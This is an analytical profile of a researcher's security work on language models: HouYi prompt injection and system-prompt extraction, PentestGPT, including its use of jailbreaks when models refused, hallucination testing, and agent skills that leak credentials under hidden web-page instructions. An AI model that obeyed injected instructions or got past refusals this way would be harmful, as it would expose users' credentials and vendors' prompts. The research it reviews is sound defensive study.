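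The researchers then built HouYi, a tool that attacks an application without access to its internals and adapts its attack based on the replies. They tested it on the original ten applications and 26 more, with five goals per application and five attempts per goal. The goals included extracting the developer's hidden instructions and getting the application to write unrelated code or spam. HouYi succeeded at least once on 31 of the 36 applications (86.1%), and on most of them it succeeded in every applicable attempt. It extracted the hidden instructions in 13 cases. Three of the five applications that resisted used specialised models instead of general-purpose ones.

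Liu and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the vendors, and ten of the 31 confirmed them. Three of the ten agreed to be named: Notion, a note-taking service with over 20 million users, and the smaller companies Writesonic and Parea. A vendor's confirmation is better evidence than the researchers' own checks, and the confirmation rate was much higher than Morest's when its paper appeared.

It's less clear how much harm the attacks could do. For Writesonic, the researchers used the extracted instructions to build a copy that gave strikingly similar answers, and the developers accepted that the leak could have this effect. For Parea, the concern was that strangers could use its paid access to a model for free. The paper puts the possible loss at 259.20 dollars a day:

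90,000 tokens a minute × 1,440 minutes × 0.002 dollars per 1,000 tokens = 259.20 dollars

(A token is a word or part of a word.) This assumes that someone abuses the service at full speed around the clock. Liu and colleagues also mention losses of millions of dollars across the industry. At Parea's rate, all 31 applications would have to be abused this way for most of a year for losses to reach even two million dollars.

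In the June study the attacker is always the user, so the victim is usually the company that runs the application. The study leaves out the more worrying form of the attack, in which someone hides the instructions in a web page or email. Kai Greshake and colleagues had described it a few months earlier.

The group tested HouYi against six proposed defences, including extra warnings to the model and a second model that screens inputs, and found that it could get past all of them. They gave no success rates for these tests. They also warned that some of their findings might stop being reproducible as applications and models changed.

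There is no recent count to compare with 31 of 36. The closest evidence concerns jailbreaks of an application, not prompt injection. CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response* describes work led by researchers at the Alan Turing Institute on coding tools such as GitHub Copilot. The system they tested rejected the vast majority of openly malicious requests, but complied with all of them when the harmful purpose was less direct. Defences against obvious attacks have improved since 2023, but indirect attacks can still succeed.

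### PentestGPT

In August 2023 the group posted *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu et al., 2023), a study of LLMs as attackers instead of targets. They examined how much of a penetration test a model could carry out and built a tool to help it do more. Deng led the work, and Li was fifth of ten authors. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2024.

The researchers chose 13 practice machines (seven easy, four medium and two hard) from two training sites. They divided the task of breaking into them into 182 sub-tasks so that partial progress would count. Because the models could only produce text, professional testers carried out the models' instructions and reported the results. The testers could not correct a model even when it was plainly wrong, but they could adjust commands written for an older version of a tool.

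Working alone, GPT-4 broke into five machines and completed 95 sub-tasks. Google's Bard broke into two machines and GPT-3.5 into one. The models failed most often because they lost track of what they had already found. PentestGPT therefore divides the work among three separate model sessions. One keeps a tree of finished and unfinished tasks and picks the next, another turns that task into commands, and the last condenses the output. With GPT-4, PentestGPT broke into eight machines, six easy and two medium. Without the session that keeps the tree, it completed 53.6% as many sub-tasks as the full version.

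The most prominent result is that PentestGPT completed 228.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-3.5 alone and 58.6% more than GPT-4 alone. These percentages are hard to reconcile, because applying them to the paper's own counts for the two models gives different totals for PentestGPT, 138 and about 151. The rise from five machines to eight is easier to trust.

Deng and colleagues also tested PentestGPT on ten machines then live on one of the sites, partly to address the objection that the models might have been trained on published solutions. It broke into five of them at least once (four, according to the paper's introduction), succeeding in 17 of 50 attempts at a total cost of 131.50 dollars. The models sometimes refused to write hacking material, so the researchers used jailbreak techniques.

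The tool received over 6,200 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within nine months. A survey, *LLM agents security duality* (2026), credits it with significantly improving the coverage and accuracy of penetration testing. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) argues that the method relies heavily on people. In one demonstration, the user worked out unaided that a firewall was blocking a tool. This was not part of the benchmark, which had strict rules, but later results give the criticism some support.

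In February 2026, Deng, Liu and colleagues, with Li as third author, retested the old tool on the 13 machines in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* The tool broke into five with GPT-4o and seven with GPT-5, fewer than the eight they had reported with the older GPT-4. The set-ups may have differed, the human testers may have helped more in 2023 than anyone intended, or both.

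The 2026 paper describes some of PentestGPT's original features, such as summarising output, as workarounds for the limits of 2023 models, and says these features matter less as models improve. A redesigned version broke into 12 of the 13 machines, but the paper still describes fully autonomous penetration testing as distant. Ten months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network that the UK AI Security Institute had built, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

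## Research at UNSW Sydney since August 2023

Li joined UNSW's School of Computer Science and Engineering as a lecturer in August 2023. By November 2026 his UNSW profile listed him as a senior lecturer, though an older staff page and his own website still listed him as a lecturer. He leads a team that works on software engineering, cybersecurity and trustworthy AI.

### A grant to explain fuzzing

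In August 2024 Li won his DECRA award for "Explainable Fuzz Testing for Software Vulnerability Detection". The Australian Research Council's *Minister's Approval for Discovery Early Career Researcher Award* (2024) lists the grant as 454,096 Australian dollars. The payments run over financial years 2024–25 to 2027–28, with about half as much in the first and last years as in the middle two, which fits three years of work starting in 2025. Holman (2024), in *Early-career researchers net $7m in funding*, reports that 200 projects nationally shared 93 million dollars that year, so Li's grant was close to the average.

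Fuzzing involves randomness, which often makes it unclear why one tool finds more bugs than another. In this project, Li proposes to study fuzzers with program analysis, which examines a program's code to work out what the program can do. He wants to use the results to improve existing fuzzers, check whether new ones work for the reasons their makers give, and teach developers.

His earlier work shows why this matters. HasteFuzz won a competition for coverage but found no more bugs than the unmodified tool it came from, and much of Steelix's success on LAVA-M was due to how other researchers had planted the bugs. The project's public summary sets no standard for a good explanation, and setting one may be the hardest part of the project.

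### Drowzee and false answers

The grant is for work on ordinary programs, but many of Li's papers since the move are about testing AI models. One problem they address is hallucination, when a model states something fluent but false. Testers had mostly looked for hallucinations with questions that people wrote and answered by hand, which takes a lot of work, and the answers go out of date as the facts change. *Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) generates both the questions and the correct answers automatically. Ningke Li, of Huazhong University of Science and Technology, and Yuekang Li share first authorship, and Yi Liu is the third author.

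Drowzee works in four steps:

1. It collects facts from Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata. Each fact consists of two things and a relation between them, such as "Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu". The researchers gathered about 1.65 million facts and, borrowing the fuzzing term, call each one a seed.
2. It derives new facts with the logic programming language Prolog. If A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. Drowzee has five kinds of rule, one of which chains the others together. From the lists of awards that Haruki Murakami and Bob Dylan have won, for example, Prolog can work out whether they have any award in common.
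3. It turns the derived facts into yes-or-no questions. It also reverses some of them, for instance by changing "could share similar symptoms" to "have totally different symptoms", so that the correct answer changes from yes to no.
4. It asks the model for an answer and for the facts behind that answer, and compares those facts with the ones it started from.

The last step is included because a model can be right by accident, which a test that marked only the yes or no would miss. The researchers asked a small version of Meta's Llama 2 whether General Dmitry Karbyshev, who died in 1945, and the physicist Louis Bernacchi had taken part in the same war. It correctly answered yes, but it also gave Karbyshev's year of birth as 1960, described him as fighting in the Russian invasion of Ukraine, and cited BBC News as a source.

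To catch such cases, Drowzee turns the model's stated facts into a network, with things as points and relations as links. It builds a second network from the true facts and measures the overlap:

overlap = items in both networks ÷ items in either network

It calculates this once for the points and once for the links, and treats a score below 0.8 on either as a hallucination. A low score for the points suggests the model used wrong facts, and a low score for the links suggests it reasoned badly.

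Li and colleagues put 7,200 questions to six models. GPT-4 did best, hallucinating in 24.7% of its answers, compared with 42.1% for GPT-3.5. One of two small open models had the highest rate, 59.8%, while two larger open models did better than GPT-3.5. Bad reasoning accounted for about half of the hallucinations and wrong facts for about 40%. The models were especially weak on questions about time. In one test, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 a list of 2023 wildfires that was not in chronological order, and it answered that the first fire listed had happened first.

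These rates describe models that have since been replaced, and they depend heavily on the scoring. Taken literally, the overlap formula penalises short answers. If the true network has four links and an answer contains only three of them, the overlap is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, and Drowzee reports a hallucination although the answer contains nothing false. "I don't know" counts as a correct answer, so a model that never answered a question would have had a perfect score, as it would have in the 2023 jailbreak study.

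The researchers checked the 0.8 threshold on 270 answers, and Drowzee classified all of them correctly. From this they estimated its accuracy in flagging hallucinations with a rule of Laplace's for judging how likely an unbroken run is to continue:

(270 + 1) ÷ (270 + 2) = 99.6%

They had used the same 270 answers to choose the threshold, however, so the estimate is probably too high.

Li and colleagues stretch the term "metamorphic testing" when they apply it to Drowzee. ASTER, the test for stuttered speech, compared two outputs of the same system and did not need the right transcript. Drowzee works out the right answer and marks the model against it, so it is closer to an automatic exam. If the facts it starts from are wrong, the answers it works out can be wrong too. The paper's illustration of one rule starts from the "fact" that Murakami won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, which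 its introduction gives as an example of a hallucination.

To fix this, the researchers tried editing individual facts inside a model, which worked for fewer than 1,000 facts at a time. UNSW lists a 2026 journal paper that adds temporal logic, a formal way of reasoning about time, to the detection of such hallucinations. *Socrates or Smartypants*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, uses logic programming to test how well models reason.

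A 2024 study, co-authored with Yi Liu, Deng and others, classifies and detects glitch tokens, which are entries in a model's vocabulary that make it behave erratically. *SceneJailEval*, also presented at AAAI in 2026, assesses whether a jailbreak has succeeded. The 2023 study had counted any coherent prohibited answer as a success, even a useless one, whereas SceneJailEval scores answers on several dimensions and adapts its criteria to the scenario.

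### From chatbots to agents

An agent is a model that can use tools and run code, so unlike a chatbot, it can act on a bad answer as well as give one. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting models to outside data and services. *Help or Hurdle?* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) examined whether these connections help. Li is the last of its five authors.

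Song and colleagues measured whether a model uses a tool without being told to, whether it follows instructions to use one, whether its results improve, and how much extra computing the tools require. They tested six commercial models with 30 sets of tools on tasks in general knowledge, reasoning and programming. They concluded that the results challenge the common assumption that connecting models to tools makes them perform better. The study took around 20,000 calls and cost over 6,000 US dollars, or about 30 cents a call. The 2023 jailbreak study cost just over one cent per query, though it used different models and much simpler tasks.

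Li has also continued to study models as attackers, as the group had with PentestGPT. In *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, Jin, Fu and Li (2025) tested how well LLMs write exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. "Script kiddies" are attackers who rely on tools made by more skilled people, and the researchers wanted to know whether a chatbot could supply the missing skill. Findings from early 2025 are now out of date. By December 2026, as Kovacs reported, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network.

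### Credentials leaked by agent skills

An agent skill is a package that an agent loads to perform a task, usually containing instructions for the model and code for it to run. Many agents run skills on the user's computer, where the code can read files and stored passwords without asking permission for each one. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how skills expose passwords, access keys and other credentials. Zhihao Chen of Griffith University in Australia was the lead author. Yi Liu, now also at Griffith, was one of two corresponding authors, and Deng and Li were fourth and fifth of the ten authors.

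By 12 February 2026, a marketplace called SkillsMP had listed 170,226 skills in total. The researchers searched the text and code of a random tenth, 17,022, for signs of credential handling, which left 3,156. They ran each one in isolation with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and supplied fake credentials that carried a unique marker, which made a possible leak almost as easy to detect as a crash. If a marker appeared in network traffic, in an unexpected file or in the program's output, the skill had exposed the credential.

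Each skill ran three times normally and three times with hostile instructions hidden in material it read, such as a web page. The group's 2023 study had left out this indirect form of prompt injection. Of the 3,156 skills, 1,427 behaved suspiciously. Three researchers then compared each skill's behavior with its documentation and cleared 907 that had a legitimate reason to send the credential.

The remaining 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, had 1,708 security issues. Chen and colleagues judged 83 of these skills malicious and 437 carelessly written. The table shows how the carelessly written skills exposed credentials, some in more than one way.

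| Type of leak | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Printed in logs or other output | 1,007 | 352 |
| Written into the code, documentation or settings | 249 | 107 |
| Passed insecurely, for example on the command line | 110 | 77 |
| Left behind in temporary files or command histories | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 1,371 | 437 |

Programmers often print a value to check that their code works and then forget to remove the line. This usually does little harm on a developer's own machine. But an agent adds a program's output to the model's input, so if that output includes a credential, anyone who can question the agent or slip instructions into its input may be able to extract the credential.

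The malicious skills relied on descriptions that did not match their behaviour. One advertised weather forecasts, but its code sent the user's credential file to an attacker. About 37% of the malicious skills combined several kinds of attack, typically running disguised code and then taking remote control of the computer.

Chen and colleagues reported all 520 skills to SkillsMP, whose maintainers acknowledged the findings and began to act within 48 hours. The maintainers have since removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers have fixed 91.6% of the cases where code contained credentials. But people had already copied many of the projects, and more than 50 independent copies still contained credentials that the original developers had deleted. Developers therefore have to cancel exposed credentials as well as delete them.

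The sample was random, so the whole marketplace probably held about 5,200 affected skills, about 830 of them malicious. The researchers reported only the skills they had confirmed, so most of the others may have stayed in the marketplace. The number of affected skills could be higher, because the code analysis fully covered only Python and JavaScript and could not follow a credential once the program copied it to another variable.

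Some of the paper's most prominent claims are weaker than these basic counts. The paper reports that 466 of the 520 skills leaked credentials during normal execution. But it also classifies 237 of the 520 as leaking reliably only under attack, which leaves at most 283 that leaked reliably in ordinary use. The counts of 466 and 237 are compatible only if "normal" includes runs in which the skill read a hostile page.

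The paper also reports that 397 of the affected skills (76.3%) could be detected only by analysing text and code together. But the first round of filtering flagged only 111 skills on both grounds, so at least 286 of the 397 were first flagged on text or code alone, and both were needed only to confirm the leak.

Chen and colleagues blame AI coding assistants for some of the carelessness, because the development records of 72% of the skills with credentials in their code showed signs of AI help. This is weak evidence without the same figure for the other skills. If that were also 72%, the assistants would have made no difference.

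Chen and colleagues advise agent makers to give the model and the skill separate memory and network access, and to remove anything that looks like a credential from a program's output before the model reads it. They advise skill developers to give each skill access only to the credentials it needs, to clean its output, and to scan every skill for secrets before publishing it. This 2026 advice is for engineers and proposes no new regulation. It reflects the joint views of ten authors, and the policy recommendations in the 2023 jailbreak study were also joint views.

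### Fuzzing alongside the AI work

Li has not given up fuzzing for AI. UNSW lists three new fuzzers from 2026 alone:

- MUTATO improves fuzz drivers by varying the options that they pass to a library's functions.
- RamFuzz uses an LLM to guide a greybox fuzzer towards memory errors in which a program reads or writes outside the valid range.
- LifeFuzz looks for vulnerabilities in Windows drivers, the software that connects the operating system to devices, when the flaw involves more than one of a driver's routines.

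RamFuzz uses a model to help test a program, whereas Li's AI security work tests the models themselves. Sheikh Mahbub Habib co-wrote another 2026 paper, on finding the root causes of faults automatically, so Li's connection with his former industrial partners continued after he left the Continental lab.

Yi Liu and Deng did not co-author the work on the three fuzzers, but they still regularly publish with Li on AI security and agents. Besides the credential study and the new version of PentestGPT, both worked with him on two other 2026 studies of agent skills, which Chen and colleagues summarise. *Agent Skills in the Wild* found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. This is much higher than the credential study's 3.1% because it covers several kinds of flaw, not only leaked credentials. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. Li, Yi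 Liu and Deng also appear to have worked together on SAF, a 2026 tool that lets AI agents analyse a program's code without running it.
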